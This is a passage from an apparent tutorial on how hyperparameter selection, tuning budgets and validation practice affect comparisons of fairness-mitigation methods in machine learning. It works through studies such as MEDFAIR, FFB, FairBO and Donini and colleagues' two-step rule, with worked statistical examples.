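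In *MEDFAIR*, a benchmark for medical images, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) found that earlier papers differ greatly in how they select models and that some don't specify a rule. One of the three rules they studied picks the model whose worst-served group does best, from among those where no group could do better without another doing worse. Because this rule doesn't use the gap between groups, a model gains nothing by doing worse on the better-served group to narrow the gap, whereas the smallest-gap rule would reward that.

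Choosing the model with the smallest gap among those that are accurate enough also has a legal use. In the United States, a firm may be liable for discrimination if it refuses a less discriminatory alternative that would serve its business equally well. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, describe a firm that keeps retraining its model, discards any version below an accuracy threshold, and uses the one with the smallest measured gap in selection rates. They propose that the firm stop when the expected benefit of one more model is less than the cost of training it. In their experiments on credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than ten.

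### The two-step rule of Donini and colleagues

Donini and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, proposed a method that adds a fairness constraint to a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. They selected the hyperparameters in two steps:

1. Calculate the accuracy of every configuration by ten-fold cross-validation and find the highest.
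2. Shortlist the configurations with more than 90% of that accuracy, and choose the one on the list with the smallest equal opportunity gap.

The grid had 30 values for the penalty on errors, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 10,000. SVMs with a curved boundary had a second hyperparameter with four values, making 120 configurations and 1,200 fits per search. Donini and colleagues fixed the fairness strength at its strictest value instead of tuning it. On four of the five datasets, they repeated the whole procedure ten times and reported the mean and standard deviation of the test results. On Adult, they used the training and test sets supplied with the data, so those results have no standard deviation.

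They applied the same rule to an ordinary SVM to check whether selecting hyperparameters differently would be enough to make it fair. These are the test results for curved boundaries with the group included as an input, each given as accuracy and then gap:

| Dataset | Ordinary SVM, chosen for accuracy | Ordinary SVM, two-step rule | New method, two-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 0.79, 0.14 | 0.78, 0.13 | 0.79, 0.03 |
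| COMPAS | 0.76, 0.18 | 0.73, 0.14 | 0.73, 0.05 |
| Adult | 0.84, 0.18 | 0.82, 0.14 | 0.81, 0.01 |
| German Credit | 0.74, 0.12 | 0.74, 0.10 | 0.73, 0.05 |
| Drug | 0.82, 0.45 | 0.81, 0.38 | 0.80, 0.07 |

The selection rule reduced the ordinary SVM's gap by 1 to 7 points, and the new method's gap was another 5 to 31 points smaller. This comparison is much better than one against a baseline selected only for accuracy, because it separates the effect of the method from that of the selection rule.

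The 90% threshold is loose. In the invented table it is 76.5%, which just excludes E, so the rule picks D. If the best accuracy had been 84.0%, the threshold would have been 75.6% and the rule would have picked E. The same could happen on Adult, where 90% of the SVM's 84% accuracy is slightly less than the 76% that a classifier gets by predicting a low income for everyone. The baselines in the table still had gaps of 10 points or more, so the search evidently didn't pick such classifiers, but the rule allows it. A tolerance of one or two points would be safer.

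The choice of datasets may also have favored the new method slightly. Donini and colleagues only used datasets on which an ordinary SVM, selected with the two-step rule, had a gap above 10 points. When the gap is noisy, a dataset can pass that test because the baseline happened to look unusually unfair. This could matter for German Credit, where the baseline's gap was 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.06, but it can't explain the result on Drug.

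### Why the winning validation gap is too small

Suppose that 20 configurations all have a true gap of 0.10, and that the validation data measure each gap with a standard error of 0.03. Some gaps will look larger than 0.10 and some smaller, and the smallest-gap rule picks whichever looks smallest. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the smallest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard errors below the true value:

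0.10 − 1.87 × 0.03 = 0.044

The configuration the search found is no fairer than the rest. Its expected gap on new people is 0.10, although during the search its gap appeared to be less than half that of a typical configuration.

In a real search the errors aren't independent, because every configuration makes predictions about the same validation people. If those people happen to make one model look fair, they probably make similar models look fair too. Repair levels of 0.50 and 0.55, for example, may lead to nearly the same decisions. If the errors of any two configurations have a correlation of r, the term subtracted from 0.10 shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r):

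| Configurations | Expected smallest gap, independent errors | Expected smallest gap, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.065 | 0.084 |
| 20 | 0.044 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.066 |

Sharing the validation data weakens the bias but doesn't remove it. The bias also grows with the number of configurations, so comparing methods by their validation gaps would favor the method with the larger grid.

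Usually the configurations do differ in their true gaps, and then part of the apparent improvement is real. With independent errors and normally distributed true gaps, the real part is, on average:

variance of the true gaps / (variance of the true gaps + variance of the measurement errors)

If the true gaps vary around 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the standard error is still 0.03, true differences account for 0.0004/0.0013, or about 31%, of the variance in the measured gaps. The best of 20 configurations would then average a validation gap of about 0.033 and a true gap of about 0.079. The search found a fairer model, but most of the apparent improvement will disappear on the test data.

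Validation gaps can also be too large. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the chosen models generally looked fairer on the test data than on the validation data, probably because the validation set had 10% of the data and the test set had 25%. With 28 professions and four groups, many true positive rates depended on only a few people, and noise makes absolute gaps larger on average. This effect was apparently stronger than the bias from selection, but readers can't tell which is larger from a validation gap alone.

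Sometimes the search also returns a worse configuration than one it had already found. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) call this overtuning and measure how often it happens in seven published collections of tuning results. Excluding the 38.5% of searches in which tuning barely improved the test result, about 60% showed no overtuning. In about 10%, the final choice did worse on new data than the default configuration or the first one tried.

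Schneider and colleagues then analyzed one of the collections in more detail, using 14,400 searches of 500 configurations each. The odds of overtuning were about 38% lower with five repeats of five-fold cross-validation than with a single validation part, and about 47% lower with 5,000 rows of data than with 500. These searches optimized accuracy and similar measures. Overtuning is probably more common when the goal is a small fairness gap, because estimates of the gap are noisier than estimates of accuracy.

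### Keeping the test data out of the choice

A test result is free of this bias only if the test data had no influence on which configuration was chosen. If a researcher compares 20 configurations on the test data and reports the best, the test data have served as validation data, and the calculation above applies to the published number.

Schelter and colleagues found this fault in Friedler and colleagues' benchmark, along with several others. They also examined AIF360, IBM's fairness toolkit.

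One problem was that the benchmark dealt with missing values before it split the data. If a program fills in missing ages with the average age of all the rows, information about the test people leaks into the training data. The benchmark deleted incomplete rows instead, so it leaked nothing in this way. Both programs also transformed the input features before splitting, but they only used operations that treat each row separately, such as recoding categories. Schelter and colleagues were concerned that a user who added a step such as scaling in the same place would cause a leak without noticing. Choosing hyperparameters on the test data was therefore the only actual leak among these faults.

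The untuned baselines were probably a bigger problem for the comparison. Friedler and colleagues searched over the fairness-strength parameters but left the ordinary classifiers at their default settings. A method with 21 repair levels therefore had 21 chances to score well on the test data, while the baseline had one.

The features weren't on a common scale either, which can make some classifiers much less accurate. When Schelter and colleagues tested this on the Ricci data, logistic regression often had an accuracy below 50% without scaling, while decision trees were unaffected.

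The benchmark's splits had no fixed seed. AIF360's splits did, but some of its other components, such as its training methods, had no common seed to set. A user could therefore repeat the split but not necessarily the model.

Schelter and colleagues' own software, FairPrep, separates the data in three phases:

1. It learns everything from the training part, including how to fill in missing values, how to scale the features and how to apply any preprocessing method. It then applies the same steps to the validation part.
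2. It calculates accuracy and fairness measures for every model on the training and validation parts. The user supplies a function that picks one model from these results.
3. It applies the stored steps and the chosen model to the test part and returns the final measures.

This prevents accidental use of the test data, but a researcher can still run all three phases, look at the test result, change the grid and start again.

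Schelter and colleagues used FairPrep to test whether tuning the baseline affects how much the results vary. They split German Credit into 70% training, 10% validation and 20% test data, using 16 seeds. They trained logistic regression and decision trees with default settings and with settings chosen by five-fold cross-validation. They combined these classifiers with two preprocessing methods (reweighing, and Feldman and colleagues' repair at levels 0.5 and 1) and two postprocessing methods, for 1,344 runs.

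In many of the combinations, the tuned models were more accurate and their fairness results varied less between seeds. This was clearest with repair and reweighing. Schelter and colleagues suggest that the large variation between splits in the earlier benchmark "might be an artifact" of untuned baselines, although they state in their abstract that it often is.

Poor tuning could plausibly explain some of the variation. The logistic regression used stochastic gradient descent, which learns from a few examples at a time and can stop far from the best solution if the learning rate is poor. Better settings would make its results steadier. But tuning can't remove the sampling error of a 200-person test set, which is about 7 points for the gap between men's and women's approval rates. The evidence is also limited to scatter plots for one dataset, with no test of whether the variances differ. It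 is a good reason to tune baselines, but it doesn't show that tuning would eliminate the variation between splits.

### Nested cross-validation

A single test part wastes data when the dataset is small, since most of the people never contribute to the test result. Nested cross-validation uses everyone for testing once while still keeping the test people out of the choice. With five outer and five inner folds, it works as follows:

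1. Divide the data into five outer parts and set one aside.
2. Run the whole grid search on the other four, using five-fold cross-validation within them, and apply the selection rule.
3. Retrain the chosen configuration on all four parts and score it on the part set aside.
4. Do the same with each of the other outer parts set aside in turn, and average the five scores.

*Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (Wainer and Cawley, 2018) compares nested cross-validation with flat cross-validation, which uses the same folds to choose the configuration and to report its score. The flat score is too optimistic because choosing the best score favors configurations that did well on those folds partly by chance. The smallest of 20 validation gaps is too small for the same reason.

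The nested version costs much more. With G configurations, k inner folds and K outer folds, the number of models is:

K × (k × G + 1)

Five-by-five nested cross-validation of the 252 configurations in the repair example requires training 5 × (5 × 252 + 1) = 6,305 models, compared with 1,260 for flat cross-validation. Repeating the nested version ten times with new splits would require 63,050.

The five outer rounds may produce different configurations, such as a repair level of 0.6 in one and 0.9 in another, so the average score describes the whole tuning procedure rather than one setting. To get a model for use, the researcher runs the search once more on all the data. Researchers who propose a method usually make claims about how it performs after tuning, so a score for the whole procedure is the right kind of evidence.

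Wainer and Cawley tested whether nested cross-validation is worth the extra computation when choosing between classification algorithms. They compared it with flat cross-validation using 12 algorithms on 115 datasets. For each of six random splits of a dataset, they chose an algorithm using one half of the data and tested the choice on the other half. Flat cross-validation usually picked an algorithm that was as good for practical purposes, provided the algorithms had few hyperparameters. Its scores were optimistic, but by similar amounts for each algorithm, so the ranking changed little.

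The experiment measured only accuracy, and flat cross-validation is riskier for fairness comparisons. A mitigation method usually has at least one more hyperparameter than its baseline, and the fairness gap is noisier than accuracy, so flat cross-validation may well overestimate the mitigation method's performance more than the baseline's. That would favor the mitigation method in the comparison.

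Small folds also make the choice of configuration noisy. In five-by-five nested cross-validation on German Credit, an inner fold has about 32 people recorded as women with good credit, compared with about 40 in an ordinary test set of one-fifth of the data. Small samples also bias the absolute gap upward, and averaging the gaps from the five folds would keep that bias. A researcher can reduce both problems by combining the predictions from all five folds and calculating one gap per configuration, which would be based on about 160 of these women.

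## How the amount of tuning changes the ranking

If a researcher tries one method at 50 settings and runs another once at its default settings, the first will usually look better, even if the two are equally good. A method's tuning budget is the number of settings a researcher tries for it, and unequal budgets can reverse a ranking.

Suppose a random configuration of method A is just as likely to do well as a random configuration of method B, and a researcher tries 50 configurations of A and one of B. Each of the 51 results has the same chance of being the best, so A wins with probability 50/51, or 98%. If the researcher tries ten configurations of B instead, A still wins with probability 50/60, or 83%.

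A large enough budget can even make a worse method win. Suppose that all configurations have similar accuracy and that A's fairness gaps are normally distributed around 10 points with a standard deviation of 2. Method C is better, with gaps around 7 points and the same spread. The smallest gap the researcher should expect to find is:

| Configurations tried | Method A (points) | Method C (points) |
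|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

With 50 tries, A has a gap of 5.5 points and appears to beat C, which has a gap of 7.0 if the researcher runs it only once. Giving C five tries would restore the correct order. The first few tries matter most. Going from one try to five reduces the expected gap by 2.3 points, while going from 50 to 100 reduces it by only half a point.

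A clean test set doesn't correct for unequal tuning. It exposes advantages that came from luck, but here the researcher has found a model that really is fairer, so it will also score better on the test data. That doesn't show that the method is better, because the rival might have improved just as much with the same tuning.

Programmers usually choose default settings to work reasonably well on many datasets, not at random, so a single default run may be less of a handicap than the table suggests. But they mostly choose them for accuracy, and a default fairness strength that suits one dataset may be far too weak or too strong for another. Some tuning also goes unreported. People who develop a method try many versions of it before the final experiment, and they probably seldom do this for its rivals.

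### A benchmark with one standard setting

One response is to run every method under the same conditions, as Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) did in *FFB*, the Fair Fairness Benchmark. (The Han of *Fair Enough* is a different person.) They compared seven inprocessing methods for neural networks with an unconstrained baseline on 14 tabular and image datasets, and added an experiment on text. The study took 45,079 training runs and 14,428 GPU hours.

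The seven methods work as follows:

- DiffDP, DiffEopp and DiffEodd add a penalty on the fairness gap to the training loss, for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds respectively. They use smooth approximations of the gap, because training needs a quantity that changes gradually.
- PRemover penalizes the mutual information between the predictions and the group, which measures how much one reveals about the other.
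- HSIC penalizes the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, another measure of dependence. It compares pairs of people in a training batch, and the penalty is large when people with similar predictions tend to belong to the same group.
- AdvDebias is a form of adversarial training in which the opposing network guesses a person's group from the predictions.
- LAFTR applies adversarial training to an internal representation of the data, which must also keep enough information to reconstruct the input.

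On tabular data, Han and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers for every method, using the same optimizer and learning rate schedule. The batch size depended only on the dataset: 32 for German Credit and COMPAS, 1,024 for Adult and 4,096 for the American Community Survey tasks. For each method, they varied only the fairness strength, with 15 values for HSIC, 14 for DiffDP and ten for LAFTR. Their appendix lists the initial learning rate as both 0.001 and 0.01. The second is probably right, because dividing 0.01 by ten every 50 steps gives 0.00001 after 150 steps, which matches the stated stopping point.

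They expressed each result relative to the baseline and plotted accuracy against fairness for all the datasets together. HSIC had the best trade-off overall. Its lead was clearest on tabular data, and it did worse on images. For most methods, raising the fairness strength reduced the gap in a predictable way. AdvDebias was the exception, with results scattered across the plots.

Han and colleagues describe training and test sets but no validation set. This matters less than it would in a table of only the best results, because their plots include every fairness strength.

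There are good reasons to fix the settings. Han and colleagues found that the accuracies earlier papers reported on Adult differed by as much as 17 percentage points. They attribute this to differences in data preparation and splits. Comparing numbers across such papers is therefore weak evidence of which method is better. With one standard setting, a researcher can't quietly choose a learning rate that suits their own method, and other people can add a method to the benchmark without repeating all the earlier runs. Fixing the settings is also a reasonable way to isolate the effect of a penalty, since nothing else differs between the runs.

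Using a batch size of 1,024 for every method isolates the effect of the penalty only at that batch size. It may suit one penalty much better than another, in which case the choice of batch size determines the ranking. Most people who use these methods can change the batch size, so they care more about how well each method works after reasonable tuning.

### The same methods under other settings

Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, tested how far the benchmark's ranking depends on its settings. (Ganesh also led the study of data order.) They took the code from FFB, kept its seven methods and used seven tabular datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a bank marketing dataset, a larger census dataset called KDDCensus, and the income and employment tasks from the American Community Survey. On each dataset they trained every method under seven settings.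 These are the ones for Adult:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Units in each hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.01 | 512, 256 |
| 1,024 | 0.01 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 0.01 | 512, 256, 256, 64 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 512, 256 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 512, 256 |
| 4,096 | 0.01 | 512, 256 |
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 512, 256 |

They also varied the random seed and gave each method three fairness strengths, which makes 21 configurations per method and dataset.

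On the Adult dataset, HSIC had the better trade-offs at the benchmark's setting, but at other settings PRemover and DiffDP did as well as HSIC, and sometimes better.

The ranking changed most with the largest batches and the highest learning rate. Most methods that had done well with other settings failed to converge, while AdvDebias and LAFTR reached good fairness scores. Ganesh and colleagues point out that people sometimes train this way to save time, for example on devices with little computing power. For other users, this is a weak reason to prefer the two adversarial methods, because they would lower the learning rate if training failed to converge.

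HSIC was also not clearly the best method on COMPAS or German Credit, even at the default settings. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that this is because HSIC learns from pairs of people within a batch, and the batches for these two datasets were small. A batch of 32 contains 496 pairs, while a batch of 1,024 contains more than half a million. About 19% of German Credit applicants belong to the smaller age group, so a batch of 32 has about six of them. The explanation is plausible, but COMPAS and German Credit are also the two smallest datasets, and HSIC may have trouble with small datasets for other reasons. Most of the datasets in FFB are large, so pooling the results hid the weakness.

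LAFTR did poorly on most datasets but surprisingly well on COMPAS. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that COMPAS was easier for it because COMPAS has the fewest input features after preprocessing. This explanation also looks doubtful, because Han and colleagues list 405 input features for COMPAS, compared with 101 for Adult and 58 for German Credit.

Finally, Ganesh and colleagues pooled the runs from all the settings and seeds and kept each method's Pareto frontier, the models that no other model of the same method beats on both accuracy and fairness. Almost every dataset had several competitive methods, including DiffDP, PRemover and HSIC on Adult and all seven methods on German Credit. They conclude that most mitigation methods can perform about equally well if tuned properly, and that a method's apparent superiority sometimes comes from the settings of the comparison.

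That is good evidence that no single method is best, but weaker evidence that the methods are equally good. Han and colleagues had advised against using four of the seven datasets to test mitigation methods, because the baseline's fairness gap was too small or too unstable. On KDDCensus and the employment task, the baseline's demographic parity gap between racial groups is only about 1.4 points, so methods have little to remove. On German Credit, the gap between age groups averages 12.2 points with a standard deviation of 6.0, which is enough noise that seven methods of different quality could easily look alike.

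The tuning was also fairly light. It covered only seven of the 27 possible combinations of three batch sizes, three learning rates and three networks. The highest strength tried for HSIC was 450, less than half of FFB's maximum of 1,000. A wider search might bring the methods closer together or separate them again.

### How a frontier can flatter a method

A frontier drawn from many runs keeps only each method's best results, so it has the same bias as any other selection of the best results. Ganesh and colleagues describe no validation data, and they appear to have used the same results to choose the models on their frontiers and to judge them. If the seed also changes the split, as it did in FFB's dataset trials, a run can reach the frontier because its test set happened to be easy.

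Giving every method the same number of runs doesn't fully correct this, because erratic methods benefit more from keeping only the best run. Suppose a steady method has gaps averaging 6 points with a standard deviation of 1, and an erratic one has gaps averaging 10 points with a standard deviation of 4. The smallest of 21 gaps would average about 4.1 points for the steady method and 2.4 for the erratic one, so the frontier would favor the erratic method even though its gaps are usually larger.

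Whether this is misleading depends on where the spread comes from. If it comes from the settings, a user can pick the same setting and expect a similarly small gap, but they can't count on that if it comes from the random seed or from which people are in the test set. Choosing each frontier on validation data and plotting the same models' test results would remove most of the luck.

Ganesh and colleagues recommend looking beyond accuracy and fairness when several methods have similar frontiers. One of their criteria is the share of people who receive different predictions from models with similar accuracy. On Adult, this share was 17% for the baseline, 28% for HSIC, 30% for DiffDP and 47% for AdvDebias. Another criterion is training time, and DiffDP took barely longer to train than the baseline.

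### Making a model fairer by tuning alone

How much the unconstrained baseline is tuned matters too, because tuning can often shrink its fairness gap without any mitigation method. *Software Engineering for Fairness* (2019), an early study of this idea, treats fairness as a second goal of ordinary hyperparameter search, alongside predictive performance.

In *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2020) trained random forests, boosted trees and neural networks with many random configurations on COMPAS. Models with nearly the same accuracy had very different fairness gaps. Switching from one random forest configuration to another reduced the gap from 0.13 to 0.04 and accuracy from 0.69 to 0.67.

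They also developed a search method, FairBO, which looks for the most accurate model whose gap is below a chosen limit. After each trial, it updates a statistical model that predicts the accuracy and the gap of configurations nobody has tried yet. It then tries the configuration with the highest value of:

expected improvement in accuracy × probability that the gap is below the limit

Suppose one configuration has an expected improvement of 1.0 point and a 20% chance of meeting the limit, and another has 0.4 points and a 90% chance. The products are 0.20 and 0.36, so FairBO tries the second.

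Perrone and colleagues compared FairBO on ordinary linear models with five methods designed for fairness. Every method got 100 tuning trials, and they repeated the experiment ten times. The table gives the average error, in percent, of the most accurate model with a demographic parity gap of at most 0.1:

| Method | Adult | German Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donini and colleagues, constrained training | 16.4 | 18.5 | 28.5 |
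| Ordinary model tuned with FairBO | 17.5 | 19.6 | 30.7 |
| SMOTE (rebalances the training data) | 17.8 | 20.6 | 32.1 |
| Zafar and colleagues | 18.7 | 27.2 | 41.1 |
| Donini and colleagues, preprocessing | 22.8 | 23.1 | 34.3 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 23.7 | 22.7 | 32.7 |

Only the constrained training of Donini and colleagues did better than tuning an ordinary model, by one to two points. On Adult, the adversarial method had an error of 23.7%, the same as predicting a low income for everybody, so 100 trials apparently didn't find a useful fair model with that method.

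These numbers come from the validation data that guided the search, and there was no separate test set. The errors are therefore probably too low, and some of the chosen models may exceed the limit on new people. German Credit has only 300 applicants in its validation data, so the standard error of the gap between men and women is nearly 6 points, and a model with a true gap of 15 points would sometimes appear to satisfy a limit of 10. Because the tuning budgets were equal, the ranking is more trustworthy than the numbers.

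The hyperparameters that affected the gap most were usually those that control regularization, such as the maximum tree depth in a random forest. Perrone and colleagues explain this with a linear model that has the group as an input, uncorrelated with the other features. Changing a person's recorded group changes their score by the weight on the group, which changes the decision only if the score is within that distance of the threshold. A smaller weight therefore means a smaller gap, and regularization shrinks all the weights, including the one on the group.

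Extreme regularization shrinks every weight to zero, so the model makes the same prediction for everyone and is useless. The regularization strength therefore acts much like the fairness-strength parameter of a mitigation method, but tuning a baseline only for accuracy doesn't use it that way.

*Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), whose lead author, Cruz, also led *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, modified three common search procedures to optimize for fairness as well as predictive performance in a bank's fraud detection. Each had the same training budget as an ordinary search. Over 15 runs, the resulting models were on average 111% better on the fairness measure, with 6% lower recall (the share of fraud caught). The gains were smaller on the test data than on the validation data. Adding a mitigation method to the search rarely changed which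 model was selected, which suggests that tuning had already achieved most of what that method could offer.

*Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries* (2022) describes a search for both the fairest and the least fair configurations at each level of accuracy. The search is meant to help programmers avoid the unfair configurations, but a researcher could also use one of them as an easy baseline to make a new method look good.

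Probably no single fair configuration could serve as a baseline for everyone. *Predicting Fairness of ML Software Configurations* (2024) reports that a statistical model can predict fairness from the hyperparameters if the dataset and the protected attribute stay the same. When the data came from a later period, the predictions carried over only for some algorithms, datasets and attributes. A baseline therefore needs to be tuned again on each dataset.

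Tuning doesn't generally replace mitigation methods. In Donini and colleagues' comparison, their method reduced the gap much more than choosing an ordinary model for fairness did. But when a paper compares its method only with a baseline tuned for accuracy, readers can't tell how much of the gain would have come from tuning the baseline for fairness.

### Fairness for free with ten times the budget

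Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021), in *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, found that tuning can often make a model fairer without any loss of accuracy. They tuned mitigation methods, so their study doesn't show what tuning alone can do, but it does show how strongly a conclusion can depend on the amount of tuning.

They used one method that penalizes differences between intersecting groups, such as Black women and white men, and one form of adversarial debiasing. The grid for the ordinary neural network had 96 configurations: three network shapes and two values each for batch size, learning rate, dropout, activation function and regularization. Islam and colleagues chose the most accurate of these. They then tuned each mitigation method in two ways:

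- In the full search, they combined all 96 configurations with ten fairness strengths and trained 960 models.
- In the stage-wise search, they kept the settings of the best ordinary model and tried only the ten strengths.

A result counted as "fairness for free" if the model was fairer than the ordinary one and at least as accurate on the validation data. With the full search of 960 trials, many models qualified on COMPAS and a considerable number did on Adult and the bank data. With the stage-wise search of ten trials, only one model on COMPAS met the criteria for most of the fairness measures, and none did on the other two datasets. A researcher who ran only the smaller search would have concluded that fairness reduces accuracy, although the full search showed that it often doesn't.

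The stage-wise search differed in its number of trials and also used settings that suited the ordinary model. Copying the baseline's hyperparameters can put the mitigation method at a disadvantage, even though it may look fair.

The test results for adversarial debiasing with the full search were:

| | Ordinary model | Adversarial debiasing, 960 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, accuracy | 68.8% | 69.4% |
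| COMPAS, gap by race | 14.5 points | 2.6 points |
| Adult, accuracy | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| Adult, gap by gender | 18.4 points | 14.9 points |

Islam and colleagues give no standard deviations. The COMPAS test set has about 1,444 people, so the gain in accuracy is about nine more correct predictions and could easily be chance. The reduction in the gap by race is much too large to be chance. On Adult, the gap shrank modestly without loss of accuracy, but most of it remained.

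The comparison also lacks an ordinary model chosen for fairness. Some of the 96 ordinary networks were probably fairer than the one selected and almost as accurate. Islam and colleagues note that equally accurate models can differ in fairness. Training 960 ordinary networks and choosing among them with the same rule would have separated the effect of the penalty from the effect of the larger search.

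### Ways to equalize the effort

Treating every method equally is hard because methods differ in how many hyperparameters they have and how long they take to train.

The simplest way to equalize tuning effort is to use the same grid for all the settings that the methods share. A mitigation method still gets more trials than the baseline, because the researcher tries each setting at several fairness strengths. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) applies one selection rule to the candidates of every mitigation method. Among models with at least 95% of the unconstrained model's accuracy, the rule picks the one with the smallest average of two gaps. This prevents the new method, whose trade-off weight had nine possible values, from getting a more favorable rule than the others. But a shared rule equalizes the effort only if the methods have similar numbers of candidates.

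Another approach is to give each method the same number of trials, as Perrone and colleagues did. The baseline can use its additional trials to search a finer grid. Equal numbers of trials tend to favor methods with few hyperparameters, since 60 trials allow nearly eight values each for two hyperparameters but fewer than three each for four. The results also depend on the search procedure. With a limit of 0.05 on the gap, FairBO found its best fair random forest on Adult five times faster than random search. An ordinary search for accuracy sometimes got stuck among unfair models and found none that met the limit.

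Giving each method equal computing time accounts for how long each trial takes. On KDDCensus, Ganesh and colleagues needed about 6 minutes 50 seconds to train a model with DiffDP and 10 minutes 5 seconds with HSIC. In 24 hours, a researcher could try about 210 configurations of DiffDP but only 142 of HSIC. Postprocessing benefits even more from this rule, because one trained model is enough to try hundreds of thresholds. However, researchers proposing a new method would need to report their hardware and the quality of their code, since a slow implementation would complete fewer trials.

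With the same method and computing time, the number of trials can still vary widely depending on the search algorithm. In *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, random search could try 21 configurations, while Hyperband could try 128. Hyperband starts by training many configurations briefly, then drops the worst and continues with the rest. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (2023) also used computing budgets to make its comparison fair when tuning each method by grid search.

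Some researchers deliberately tune rival methods more than their own. Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2026), in *DISCO*, propose a penalty that makes a network's predictions independent of an attribute such as skin tone among cases with the same true label. They tested two versions against seven rivals on image and text datasets. They took the hyperparameter ranges for each method from earlier work and gave most rivals a larger grid than their own method, so if their method still beats those rivals, the reason can't be that the rivals were tuned less. On FairFace, a dataset of face photographs, their better version had a balanced accuracy of 0.860 ± 0.006 on an unbiased test set, compared with 0.846 ± 0.006 for the best rival.

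A loss is harder to interpret when the rival was tuned more. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds in front of misleading backgrounds, a rival called CIRCE reached 0.894 ± 0.010 and the better version of DISCO reached 0.874 ± 0.008. Kavak and colleagues suggest that CIRCE's larger search budget might explain its win. CIRCE could also be better on this dataset, and rerunning it with a smaller grid would help separate the two explanations. A larger grid isn't always an advantage, because many of its values may be useless. A method's inventors also know which values are worth trying, and no rule about the number of trials can remove that advantage.

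### Reporting results for every budget

Researchers can report the best result as a function of the number of trials, which avoids choosing a single tuning budget. Perrone and colleagues plot such curves for their search procedures. For a random search, a researcher can calculate the whole curve from the completed trials without training more models.

Suppose a search tried N configurations, and sort their gaps from smallest to largest. If the researcher had tried only n of them, chosen at random, the probability that the i-th smallest gap would have been the best is:

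C(N − i, n − 1) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each gap by its probability and adding up the results gives the expected best gap for a budget of n. Take five configurations that are all accurate enough, with gaps of 4, 6, 7, 9 and 14 points:

| Budget (configurations) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected smallest gap (points) | 8.0 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

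Suppose a rival method reaches 5.0 points after two tries. It looks one point worse than the other method's best result from five tries, but it is 0.7 points better when both methods are limited to two.

For each possible set of n configurations, the researcher should take the one with the best validation result and enter its test gap in this calculation. Its validation gap is too small because it was used to choose the configuration. The curves of two methods may cross, with one method ahead after five trials and the other after fifty, which a table with one row per method would hide.

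## Comparing methods that reach different levels of accuracy and fairness

In many results tables, one method is more accurate and another is fairer. In the Adult results from *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, for example, reweighing is more accurate and FairProj is fairer. Choosing between them requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for a smaller fairness gap, and people will disagree about that. The table also has no result for reweighing with a gap as small as FairProj's, so readers can't tell how accurate reweighing would be at that level of fairness.

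### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and fairness and strictly better on at least one of them. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates. Here are invented results for two methods, each run at four settings:

| Older method: accuracy (%), gap (points) | New method: accuracy (%), gap (points) |
|---|---|
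| 84.0, 11 | 84.5, 14 |
| 83.0, 7 | 82.5, 6 |
| 81.5, 5 | 82.0, 9 |
| 80.0, 6 | 79.0, 2 |

The older method's model with 81.5% accuracy dominates its own 80.0% model, and the new method's 82.5% model dominates its own 82.0% model. The other six models, three from each method, form the combined frontier, so neither method is better overall. Among models with at least 83% accuracy, the smallest gap comes from the older method, but only the new method has a model with a gap below 3 points.

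Researchers sometimes reduce a frontier to one number, the hypervolume. With two goals, this is the area between the frontier and a reference point that the researcher picks. With a reference point of 75% accuracy and a gap of 20 points, the new method scores higher, 133 to 126. With a reference point of 80% and 15 points, the older method scores higher, 31 to 24.5.

A frontier also depends on how many settings the researcher tried. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) points out that most fairness methods don't control the trade-off directly, so researchers rerun them at many settings and hope to reach different parts of the frontier.

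### Combining frontiers from several splits

The safest way to combine results from different splits is to average each configuration's accuracy and fairness gap over all the splits, then find the frontier of those averages. Each point on the frontier represents a configuration that somebody could use.

Drawing a frontier for each split and averaging the curves is riskier. For example, two configurations might both have an accuracy of 83% on two splits, one with gaps of 4 and 10 points and the other with gaps of 10 and 4. Each split's frontier shows a gap of 4 points at 83% accuracy, so the average curve does too, but each configuration has an average gap of 7. Pooling the runs from all the splits and drawing one frontier has the same problem.

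Choosing the frontier on validation data avoids this, but some of the chosen models may dominate others on the test data. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argue against dropping the dominated models, because a user who saw only the validation results might have picked one. They suggest calculating two frontiers from the chosen models' test results. The optimistic frontier keeps the models that no other chosen model dominates, and the pessimistic frontier keeps the models that don't dominate any other. If the two frontiers are the same, no chosen model dominates another on the test data.

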